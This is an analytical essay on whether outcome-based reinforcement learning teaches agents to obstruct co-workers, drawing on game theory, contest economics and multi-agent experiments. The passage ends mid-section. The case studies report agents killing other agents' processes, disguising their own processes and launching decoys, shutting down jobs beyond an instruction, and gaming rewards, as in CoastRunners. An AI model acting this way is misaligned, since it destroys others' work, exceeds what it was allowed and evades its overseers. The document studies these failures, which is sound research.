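# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning teach agents to obstruct their co-workers?

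## Obstruction, outcome rewards and the argument that links them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to earn more reward next time. AI companies now use this method to train language models that write software, search the web and run experiments. Many of these agents work beside co-workers, meaning any other agents or people whose work depends on the same environment or resources, whether or not they share a goal. If an agent's reward depends only on whether it finished its own task, the reward does not measure what happened to its co-workers' tasks. Such training may therefore teach agents to obstruct one another, but reaching that conclusion takes several more steps and requires a definition of obstruction.

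### How reward changes behaviour

An agent's **policy** is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and is stored in the weights of a neural network. One attempt at a task is an episode, and the **return** is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward is **outcome-based** when it depends only on whether, or how well, the agent completed the task. For example, a coding agent might receive 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it fails, regardless of how it behaved during the episode.

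REINFORCE is one of the earliest training rules and the easiest to follow. The agent runs an episode, then the training software adds up the return and adjusts the weights in proportion to it. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, this makes actions more probable if they lead to high returns and less probable if they lead to low ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that a negative return directly pushes down the probability of the actions taken. The rule is crude because it adjusts the probability of every action in the episode, including those that made no difference. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the problem of discovering which actions contributed to the return **credit assignment**. Averaging over many episodes helps, as does subtracting a baseline, so that an attempt counts as good only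 if it went better than usual. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, calculates its baseline from other attempts in the same group.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at one task on a test server that it shares with a colleague. In three attempts it stops the colleague's job before running its own, and all three succeed. In the other five it waits its turn, and only two succeed before time runs out. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure 0, with nothing deducted for the colleague's lost work. The average reward is 0.625, so relative to that average each success counts as +0.375 and each failure as −0.625. The three attempts in which the agent stops the job total +1.125 and the five in which it waits total −1.125, so the next version of the policy stops the colleague's job more often.

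### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for this situation is the **Markov game**. At each step the environment is in some state, every agent picks an action, and the state and the actions together fix the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has its own reward function. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, write the expected return of a player in a form that comes, for agent *i*, to

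$$J^i(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r^i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\right]$$

where π¹ to πⁿ are the policies of all *n* agents, *s* is the state, the *a*'s are the agents' actions, *r* is agent *i*'s reward, and γ is the discount factor. The expectation averages over the episodes that these policies produce together.

The other agents' policies enter this formula in two ways. Their actions may affect agent *i*'s reward directly, as when two agents bid for one item. They also affect which states agent *i* encounters, as when a colleague's job occupies the server. Training agent *i* on its own return changes only its own policy, but its actions may change the state so that a colleague can't continue. If that helps agent *i*, its return goes up.

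In **independent learning**, each agent trains on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and described the assumption as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about what another is learning. To such a learner, a colleague's process is equivalent to a slow disk, because both delay success and removing either raises the agent's return by the same amount.

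### A test for obstruction

**Obstruction** is an action that lowers a co-worker's chance of success and that the agent chooses, or training reinforces, because of that effect. Two comparisons test for it. The first is whether the co-worker does better when the action is removed and everything else stays the same. The second is whether the agent's own reward falls when the action stays but its effect on the co-worker is cancelled. In the server example, the effect is cancelled if the stop command fails and the colleague's job keeps running where it was. The agent's success rate would then drop back towards the two in five it had when it waited, so its gain came from the interruption.

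The counterfactual account of harm, which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls the most widely accepted definition, measures how much better off someone would have been had the agent not acted or, more generally, had it followed some default. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a version for AI systems, defining harm as the expected gain in utility had the system made a default decision instead. The result therefore depends heavily on the default. The account also gives odd results when two agents each do enough to cause the same harm. If two agents each run a script that kills a third agent's job, the job would have died even if one of them had not acted, so on the simple test neither did any harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes an alternative based on causation, in which the act must cause a state of affairs that is a harm. This seems the better account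 for workspaces shared by many agents.

The comparison with the effect cancelled resembles a test for intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if he had been getting the money anyway, but he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money, and destroying the car was a side effect. Means also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to resist. Likewise, an agent that stops a colleague's job in order to free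 the server intends to stop the job, even if it would be content for the colleague to finish somewhere else.

Intention in this sense depends on what the agent believes, but training can reinforce an act because of its effect on a colleague even if nothing in the network represents that colleague. The definition of obstruction therefore covers acts that training reinforces in this way as well as acts that the agent chooses.

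Three kinds of behavior resemble obstruction. **Collateral interference** is harm to a co-worker's work that is a by-product of the agent's own work and doesn't benefit the agent. Piche and colleagues mention web crawlers that took down small code-hosting sites with the volume of their downloads; a crawler gains nothing when the site it is copying goes offline. **Free-riding** is leaving a shared effort to others while taking part of its benefit, as when an agent relies on the common test suite daily but never repairs it. **Exploitation** is taking a larger share from a co-worker who cooperates, without stopping that co-worker from acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Leibo and colleagues use as an illustration, two cooperators earn 3 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. This differs from obstruction because the exploited player can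 still do everything it could do before, including defect in the next round. Under the two comparisons alone it would count as obstruction, since the defector's extra point depends on the cooperator's loss.

### Four cases

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, about one job per twenty thousand requests. Whether this was obstruction depends on where each agent's gain came from. An agent that polls faster than its colleagues may win slots that they would otherwise have had. If reserving slots for those colleagues would wipe out its advantage, the flooding was obstruction. If all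 the agents flood at the same rate, there may be no advantage to any of them, and the damage is collateral. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing individual agents, because the total for a run doesn't show which of them gained.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5 describes agents that were solving mathematics problems when a faulty set-up placed some of them in the same directory, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many killed the agents they shared resources with. Some disguised the names of their own processes, launched decoys, or wrote background scripts to kill duplicates. Anthropic observed one instance of this in its internal monitoring. It looks like obstruction, because removing a rival frees the files and the request limit. Killing a process in self-defence, before it can kill the agent, also counts as obstruction because the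 agent still gains from the other's removal. Calling this obstruction identifies the mechanism but doesn't settle whether the agent is to blame. The same command doesn't always count as obstruction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier Claude model, instructed to end one evaluation job, shut down others too. That was collateral interference, unless the model gained from the extra shutdowns.

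*Withholding a warning.* An agent notices that a planned change will break a colleague's work and keeps quiet. Because the agent did nothing, its silence can't be compared with what would have happened had it not acted. The baseline has to be that it passes the warning on. If the two are competing for a single prize, the agent gains from silence because the colleague fails, so the silence is obstruction. If the agent only saves itself the effort of writing a message, its reward would be the same if someone else gave the warning, and the silence is closer to free-riding. Silence can also be a result of incompetence. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, with the decisive facts scattered among the members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes and groups of other Claude models in 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the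 facts was right nearly every time. Agents failed to volunteer what only they knew, or failed to press it, even though the whole group was trying to find the right answer.

*Overwriting a file unknowingly.* When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Such collisions destroy work without benefiting anyone, so they are a pure case of collateral interference. Training could still reinforce accidental overwrites if it rewarded whichever agent finished first. Some overwrites would come before a win, and the training software would credit them along with everything else in the episode. Overwriting could then become more frequent before any agent had detected what it was doing.

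### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting obstruction from outcome-based training runs as follows.

1. Outcome reward puts no value on others' work.
2. In some settings obstruction raises the agent's own expected success.
3. Training finds such acts and credits them.
4. The disposition persists with new colleagues and new tasks.

Reading a reward function is mostly enough to show whether it assigns value to others' work, and it can assign none at all. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners received points for hitting targets and not for finishing the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The crashes earned it nothing, so they were collateral interference. Outcome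 reward does give an agent a reason to protect a colleague's output when the agent needs that output to succeed, but only as a means. Commercial language models are also rarely trained on outcomes alone. Anthropic also trained Mythos 5 towards a written set of values, so its behaviour doesn't isolate the effect of outcome reward.

To test whether obstruction benefits an agent, researchers can hold the other agents' policies fixed and compare the agent's expected return with and without the obstructive act. They can then let the other agents respond, since retaliation could erase the gain over a long episode. Both tests require a set of policies to play against each other, but no training run.

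An agent can learn to obstruct others only if it first does so by chance and the reward then follows soon enough, and often enough, to stand out from the noise. Good evidence that training teaches obstruction would be a rate of obstruction that climbs over training but stays flat in a control run where obstruction brings no advantage. Leibo and colleagues came close to this in their Gathering game, where agents learned to remove rivals with a beam that earned no reward in itself. There is less public evidence for large language models. Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5 and found no clear instance of deceptive or highly surprising actions that were not at least roughly aimed at solving the task. That is reassuring about hidden goals but provides little evidence about obstruction, which is by definition aimed at the agent's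 own success. Such a review can also find obstruction only in environments that contain somebody to obstruct.

Testing for persistence requires a different experiment, in which researchers freeze the model's weights, give it unfamiliar colleagues and tasks, and compare it with a copy from before the training in question under identical instructions. Without the earlier copy, they cannot tell whether obstruction came from outcome rewards, from human writing in the training data, or from a literal reading of the instructions. The process-killing incident lacks this comparison, so it shows what a finished model did in a broken set-up but not which part of its training was responsible.

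### Why capability can look like hostility

The four premises don't require an agent to be hostile, in the sense of valuing a colleague's failure for its own sake. An indifferent agent obstructs when it knows how and doing so increases its reward. Greater skill can therefore lead it to obstruct more often without any change in its attitude to colleagues, if it has one.

Leibo and colleagues compared two sizes of network in two games and found that agents with the larger network did more of whichever rewarded behaviour was harder. In Gathering, these agents were more aggressive, because hitting a rival is harder than collecting apples. In Wolfpack, where two hunters get more reward by catching the prey together, they were less likely to hunt alone, because joint hunting was harder to learn.

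Current models raise the same problem of interpretation, because a count of lockouts or killed processes alone would not separate a model's willingness to obstruct from its ability to do so. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model the best-aligned it had released and also more capable than its predecessors at working around restrictions. After an experiment in which agents received conflicting orders for migrating the same code, the company noted that more capable models "can take forceful actions more quickly".

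Experimenters can control for skill, for example by giving every model a single command that stops a colleague's job, so that weaker models can obstruct as easily as stronger ones. They can also remove the gain from obstruction. An agent that is indifferent to its colleagues and pursues its own advantage should then leave them alone, while a hostile one would continue to obstruct them. An agent in which training has made obstruction a habit might also continue. Distinguishing it from the hostile agent requires further training without the gain, which should make a mere habit fade.

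## When getting in a colleague's way pays

An agent that learns only to raise its own return has reason to obstruct a colleague when the act adds more to that return than it costs. To put numbers on this, suppose that the agent's reward is its own success plus α times its colleague's success, where a success counts 1 and a failure 0. The number α is the **weight on others**. The expected gain from obstructing is then

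$$G=\Delta p-c-\alpha L$$

where Δp is the rise in the agent's own chance of success, *c* is the cost of the act and *L* is the fall in the colleague's chance of success. With α at 0 the agent earns an **individual reward**, and the colleague's result drops out. With α at 1 it earns the **team sum**. With α at −1 it earns a **relative reward**, which is its own success minus the colleague's.

### Two agents and a build server

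In an invented example, two coding agents share a build server, the machine that compiles and tests their programs. If neither interferes, each finishes its task with probability 0.6. If one blocks the other, the blocker succeeds with probability 0.8 and the blocked agent with probability 0.2. Blocking also lowers the blocker's reward by 0.05, for example to account for the computing time it takes. So Δp is 0.2 and *L* is 0.4.

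Under individual reward, blocking a colleague increases the agent's reward by 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The team sum also includes the colleague's loss of 0.4, so blocking changes the reward by 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25. Relative reward adds the colleague's loss to the agent's gain, for a total of 0.15 + 0.4 = +0.55. If α is the weight on the colleague's success relative to the agent's own, blocking stops increasing the agent's reward at α = 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

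If each agent has its own server, each succeeds with probability 0.8 when left alone. Blocking no longer helps the blocker, but it still cuts the colleague's chance of success to 0.2.

| Reward | α | Gain from blocking, shared server | Gain from blocking, separate servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Team sum | 1 | −0.25 | −0.65 |
| Relative | −1 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

A second server removes the incentive to block under individual reward, where it came entirely from scarcity, but not under relative reward, where an agent still gains directly from its colleague's failure. (The gain is exactly 0.55 both times by coincidence.) A developer who sees agents blocking one another over a scarce resource can therefore add capacity if the reward is individual, but has to change the reward if it is relative.

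The team sum doesn't rule out all obstruction either. If the colleague's job was likely to fail anyway, and blocking lowers its chance of success by only 0.1, the blocker on the shared server still gains 0.15 − 0.1 = +0.05 with α at 1. The two agents together complete more work than they would without the block, and a human manager might well have ordered it.

These sums treat the colleague's behaviour as fixed. Suppose that it can block too, and that two agents blocking each other on the shared server each succeed with probability 0.4. Against a colleague that blocks, an agent with an individual reward gets 0.2 if it does nothing and 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 if it blocks back. Blocking then gives the higher reward whatever the colleague does, so both agents end up with 0.35 instead of the 0.6 they would each get if neither blocked, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over a series of tasks, retaliation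 could deter an agent from blocking first, because it would gain 0.15 once and then lose 0.25 on every later task spent in mutual blocking. But a training run that treats every task as a separate episode leaves those later losses out of the return.

### Prizes for rank

Relative reward turns a pass-or-fail task into a small contest. The agent gets +1 if it alone succeeds, −1 if it alone fails, and 0 if both get the same result. Economists have studied such contests since the 1980s as a model of promotion at work. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argued that when workers' rewards depend on comparisons with one another, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, so some narrowing is efficient. In a passage quoted in *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), Lazear observes that these comparisons let people get richer either by working harder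 or by holding back their rivals.

*Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), describes how a contestant decides how much to sabotage. The expected payoff is the loser's prize, plus the chance of winning times the **prize spread** (the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's), minus the cost of effort and sabotage. A contestant adds sabotage until the cost of one more unit equals the expected gain from it. A wider spread increases the payoff to both effort and sabotage, so an employer who narrows it to prevent sabotage also gets less effort.

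Sabotage is hard to observe in real firms because people hide it, so Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009, *Sabotage in Tournaments*) studied it in the laboratory with 336 students, who stayed in the same groups of four for 30 rounds. In each group, a principal chose the total wage and the spread between the larger and smaller wage. The other three members, the agents, each chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Each unit of effort added one to the agent's own output, and each unit of sabotage subtracted one from every rival's output. The software then added a random number between −60 and 60 to each output. If the spread was positive, the agent with the highest output won the larger wage.

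Effort *e* cost the agent *e*²/70 and sabotage *s* cost *s*²/20. Because the random number spans 120, one more unit of either raises the chance of winning by 1/120 when all three agents behave alike. Setting that gain, times the spread Δ, equal to the cost of one more unit gives

$$e^*=\frac{7\Delta}{24},\qquad s^*=\frac{\Delta}{12}$$

for an agent that cares only about money. With equal wages both should be zero. With the widest spread on offer, 192, effort should be 56 and sabotage 16.

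In the basic version of the experiment, average sabotage was 5.7 when the principal paid equal wages and 11.0 when there was a prize. Effort rose from 24.9 to 37.9, but output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0 because each agent's two rivals destroyed more of it, cancelling about four fifths of the extra effort. Sabotage also increased with the wage spread, at about half the rate the theory predicts. Raising the total wage made agents work harder but didn't make them sabotage less.

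The principals chose the spread themselves, so the comparison is less clean than if the experimenters had assigned it at random. Still, the effect is in the direction the theory predicts, and the surveys by Amegashie and by Chowdhury and Gürtler list several other experiments that found the same. Evidence from sport fits too. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that when Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls.

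Some students paid to sabotage others even at equal wages, when they had no money to gain and the theory predicted no sabotage. Every player saw everyone's output after each round, so rank alone may have motivated them. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which people on fixed pay who could see their ranking also spent resources on impairing others. A trained agent may not care about rank. The students could also work out from the rules what they would gain from sabotage, whereas a reinforcement learner has to come across it by chance. The experiment with students is therefore evidence that relative reward makes obstruction profitable and that people act on the profit, but it doesn't show whether training would lead an agent to obstruct. The students' sabotage fell slightly over the 30 rounds.

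The wording of the instructions mattered as well as the incentives. The basic version called the two activities only "A" and "B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch described the setting as a workplace and called the second activity sabotage, its average level fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of the effect was under equal wages, where sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3; with a prize at stake, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be chance. Letting the whole group exchange messages reduced sabotage more, to an average of 4.4, partly because principals and agents agreed on equal wages in return for high output. This benefit disappeared in the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

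### How many rivals, and which one

An agent gains less from sabotaging one co-worker when it has more of them. Amegashie summarises an argument by Konrad that sabotaging one rival also helps all the other contestants, so the saboteur's share of the benefit shrinks as the field grows. Something similar happens in the server example if each agent has its own server and its reward is its own success minus the average success of its colleagues. Blocking one colleague then earns an agent 0.6 if it has only one colleague and 0.15 if it has four, before subtracting the 0.05 it gives up to do the blocking. With more than twelve colleagues, the gain is smaller than that 0.05.

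This protection disappears when a single act harms every colleague. A command that stops every other process on the machine earns the full 0.6 however many colleagues there are. In the student experiment, too, each unit of sabotage reduced the output of both rivals. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) found in *How many winners are good to have?* that the size of a tournament had virtually no effect on behaviour, as their model predicted.

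Saboteurs who can choose a target often choose the strongest contestant. When only the top output wins a prize, a contestant gains little by weakening anyone but the likely winner. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite theory, laboratory experiments and judo matches in support, though they also describe models in which the weakest contestant suffers most. Able people may therefore hold back early in a contest to avoid becoming targets, or not enter at all. If agents behaved this way, a developer who ranked them in a shared environment would get unreliable rankings, since the best agent might finish in the middle.

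Lazear's remedy of narrowing the prize spread works because it leaves the cost of sabotage where it was. In reinforcement learning that is true only if the reward contains a separate charge, such as the 0.05 for computing time. If blocking costs the agent nothing except time that it could have spent on its own task, halving the reward halves the cost along with the gain, and the better policy stays the same. The more useful suggestion, which Amegashie also attributes to Lazear, is to pay aggressive senior staff for their individual results instead of their rank. In the table this is the step from relative to individual reward, and it removes the incentive to block only where the agents aren't competing for something scarce. (GRPO needn't create a relative reward, since the attempts it compares may run in separate copies of the environment.)

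### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI changed the weight on others during training when it built OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy each other's base, and a copy of one neural network controlled each hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for a hero's reward as

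$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho$$

where ρᵢ is what hero *i* earned itself, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and τ is a setting that they called **team spirit**. With τ at 0, each hero keeps what it earns. With τ at 1, all five share equally.

In this formula, a hero's own earnings count for 1 − τ + τ/5, and each teammate's count for τ/5. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative weight on a teammate, α = τ/(5 − 4τ). In a team of five, a team spirit of 0.5, which is an even mixture of individual and average reward, therefore gives an α of only about 0.17. Reaching 0.375, the α at which blocking stopped being worthwhile in the server example, would require a τ of 0.75.

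OpenAI (2018) raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. According to the news report *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, the bots at first learned to act selfishly and "steal kills from each other", and began to work together once OpenAI raised τ. The formula predicts such stealing when rewards are individual and a resource is scarce, since a kill that one bot takes is no longer available to another. Stealing a kill is closer to exploitation than to obstruction, because the teammate can still go after the next one. The report gives no counts, and the bots also grew more skilled over the same period, so it can't show how much of the change was due to τ.

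Training started with individual reward to speed up learning. A hero that receives a fifth of everything its team earns gets reward for many things it had no part in, and this noise makes it harder to learn basic skills. In comparison runs, Berner and colleagues found that a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the start and 0.5 did best somewhat later. They expected 1 to be best towards the end, but the runs covered only early training. The runs also measured playing strength, not how heroes treated their teammates. Even with team spirit at 0, the heroes had some common interest, because every member of the team received a reward for winning and for destroying enemy buildings.

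OpenAI treated opponents in the opposite way, subtracting their team's average reward from each hero's. It said this was meant to keep the agents from finding situations that benefited both sides. Relative to the weight on a hero's own reward, the weight on each opponent's reward went from −0.2 with τ at 0 to −1 with τ at 1. In a game that only one side can win, this is the intended result. If a company rewarded a team of coding agents for outdoing another team on the same servers, the same formula would discourage them from obstructing teammates and reward them for obstructing everyone else.

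### Agents that train alone

Most tasks give an agent no colleague to obstruct. A coding agent, for example, typically trains alone in a **sandbox**, an isolated copy of a computer system. Both Δp and *L* are then zero for any act of obstruction, leaving only the cost. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary outcome-based training teaches obstruction directly. It also applies to relative reward, unless the agents being compared can reach each other's work.

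But the agent has no incentive to take care either. No colleague ever loses anything, so *L* is zero in every episode, and α could be 1 without changing what the agent learns. Suppose a leftover process sometimes occupies the sandbox, and stopping it raises the agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. Stopping it is right, and training reinforces it. Suppose also that the agent could first check whether the process belongs to somebody, but the time this takes lowers its reward by 0.02 per task. In the sandbox the process never belongs to anybody, so the check never helps, and training favours skipping it.

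If a developer then moves this agent to a shared server, the same command may stop a colleague's job. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the agent would still run the command, since it may have learned elsewhere to check who owns a process before stopping it. Isolation can also fail during the work, as it did for Anthropic's mathematics agents. A developer who wants the agent to learn care from the reward has to put someone in the environment whom carelessness can harm, and count that harm in the reward.

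## What agents learned in games of scarcity and exclusion

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks in games where several agents harvested the same apples and could shoot one another out of play. Each agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected itself, so its weight on others was 0. The networks were tiny by today's standards and the games were simple, but the researchers could change one property of a game at a time and see how the agents' behaviour changed. This is much harder to do with a commercial language model.

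### Dilemmas played with whole policies

In a game where two players each make one move, to cooperate or to defect, there are four possible payoffs. *R* is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and *P* is the punishment when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation *T* and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff *S*. By the definition that Leibo and colleagues use, the game is a **social dilemma** if

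$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,\qquad\text{and either}\quad T>R\quad\text{or}\quad P>S.$$

The third condition means that steady cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other. When *T* > *R*, a player has a motive to defect out of **greed**, because defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating. When *P* > *S*, the motive is **fear**, because a player facing a defector does better to defect as well. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear, because anyone who hunts the stag alone goes hungry. The two coding agents that could block each other on a shared server had payoffs of *T* = 0.75, *R* = 0.6, *P* = 0.35 and *S* = 0.2, so they had both motives.

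In a game that lasts a thousand steps, no single step amounts to cooperating or defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the two words to policies. They pick a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at others, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold form the cooperative set Π^C and policies above the higher one form the defecting set Π^D, while anything in between belongs to neither. The four payoffs become expected returns over a whole episode:

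$$R=V^{\pi^C,\pi^C},\qquad P=V^{\pi^D,\pi^D},\qquad S=V^{\pi^C,\pi^D},\qquad T=V^{\pi^D,\pi^C}$$

where *V* is the return of the player whose policy comes first in the superscript. A **sequential social dilemma** is a Markov game, together with these two sets of policies, in which the payoffs meet the conditions above from at least one starting state.

The rules of the game don't specify the returns to cooperation and defection, so researchers estimate them. They train some agents in conditions that favour cooperation and others in conditions that favour defection. They then repeatedly draw policies from the two groups, let them play an episode against each other, and enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table until the averages settle. The resulting **empirical payoff matrix** describes the incentives of someone choosing between two finished policies, but not whether training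 would produce either one. "Defection" can also mean something quite different from obstruction, depending on which behaviour the researchers measured.

### Gathering

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns a reward of 1 and reappears a set number of steps after it is picked up. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time, but neither agent gains or loses reward for the hit. Each agent was a deep Q-network. It used an image of its surroundings to estimate the return from each of eight actions, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired while both were in play.

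Agents fired more when apples were slow to return and when a hit removed a rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "cost of conflict", although the agent that fires benefits from a longer removal. An invented example shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step and needs 10 steps to hit a rival, during which it collects none. If the map grows 0.1 apples per step, two agents collect 0.05 each and one agent alone collects 0.1. The attacker therefore gives up 0.5 apples to hit its rival. It gains 2.5 apples if the rival is gone for 50 steps, but only 0.25 if the rival is gone for 5. If the map grows 0.4 apples per step, both agents already collect as fast as they can, so an attacker gains nothing by removing its rival, however long the removal lasts.

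This experiment comes close to the test for obstruction that keeps the act but cancels its effect. When tagging a rival with the beam removed it only very briefly, agents could still fire but learned to fire less. They also fired less when apples were plentiful and the rival's absence was worth little. Training therefore seems to have reinforced tagging because of what it did to the rival. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where later training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

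Agents trained on their own reward can also do great harm without obstructing each other. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the Coin Game, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Independent learners learn to grab every coin and average −0.5 each, when they would average 0.5 if they left each other's coins alone. The harm is a side effect, because an agent would still get its 1 if the other agent lost nothing.

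One weakness of the Gathering measure is that it counts shots aimed at no one. In one variant of a combat game described in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), agents attacked constantly when nobody was in range and almost stopped when an opponent came within reach. Counting attacks would have classed these agents as aggressive. The payoff matrices are better evidence that aggressive agents in Gathering did remove rivals and benefit from it. Most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found there were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one could take the apples for itself. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got.

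An agent benefits from tagging a rival only later, when it collects apples that the rival isn't there to take, so the value of tagging depends on the agent's discount factor. An apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an immediate apple with a discount factor of 0.99, but 0.07 with a factor of 0.9. Agents with higher factors tagged more, except where apples were so plentiful that no agent had a reason to. They did so even though foresight might also have discouraged tagging, since a removed rival comes back and can retaliate.

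Giving agents more memory had the opposite effect. A deep Q-network learns from a store of recent experience, and agents that stored a million steps tagged less than those that stored 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of a rival's behaviour helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim. If so, the agents obstructed less because tagging had become less effective, rather than because they were less inclined to obstruct.

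### Wolfpack and the harder skill

In Wolfpack, the second game that Leibo and colleagues designed, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are within it. Agents cooperated, meaning they hunted together, more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius was wider. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

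The payoff matrices from Wolfpack included Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the two games can look the same in a table of payoffs. In both games, a higher discount factor led to more defection and a larger memory led to less. Only network size had opposite effects: agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering, by tagging their rivals, and cooperated more in Wolfpack, by hunting jointly. Both behaviors are harder to learn than their alternatives because the agent has to take another player into account. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to track the rival to tag it. A wolf can hunt alone without regard to its partner, but to hunt jointly it has to follow the partner's movements as well as the prey's.

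Lone hunting in Wolfpack is a failure to cooperate rather than obstruction, because a wolf gets less for capturing the prey alone than it would with its partner beside it. The comparison suggests that more capable agents will obstruct more when obstructing is the harder skill. When an agent can stop a colleague's job with one short command, the harder skill may instead be arranging to share the machine.

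Leibo and colleagues inferred this explanation by comparing two sizes of network and didn't measure difficulty separately. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) varied the difficulty of the environment instead. It used a different learning algorithm to train pairs of agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent received 25 if they reached the stag together and 2 for reaching a plant, while an agent that reached the stag alone lost 1. The eight versions of the game differed in the starting positions and in whether the stag approached the nearest agent or wandered at random. In three versions, all with a wandering stag, the agents settled almost entirely on plants, for a combined reward of about 4 when they could have had 50.

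This fits the idea that agents fail to cooperate when cooperation is hard to learn, but in a fourth version the stag also wandered and the agents did learn to hunt. A wandering stag also makes joint hunting both harder and riskier, because one hunter is more likely to arrive alone and be penalized, so training may have taught the agents to avoid that risk.

### Excluding others from a common pool

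In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which overpicking can stop them from growing back. A **common-pool resource**, such as a fishery, is hard to keep people out of, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. In this game, an apple can regrow only if others remain nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of growing a new apple if there are more than four apples within two squares, 5 per cent if there are three or four, and 1 per cent if there are one or two. If there are none, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. An agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples for more to grow.

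Twelve agents then learned at the same time, each from its own reward. They too had a beam, which removed anyone it touched for 25 steps and brought neither side any reward. Since a single agent's return says little about the state of the group, Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures. With *N* agents, an episode of *H* steps, and *Aⁱ* the number of apples that agent *i* collects, these are

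$$\text{Efficiency}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i A^i}{H}\right],\qquad \text{Equality}=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|A^i-A^j|}{2N\sum_i A^i}$$

$$\text{Sustainability}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right],\qquad \text{Peace}=\mathbb{E}\left[N-\frac{1}{H}\sum_i\sum_t I^i_t\right]$$

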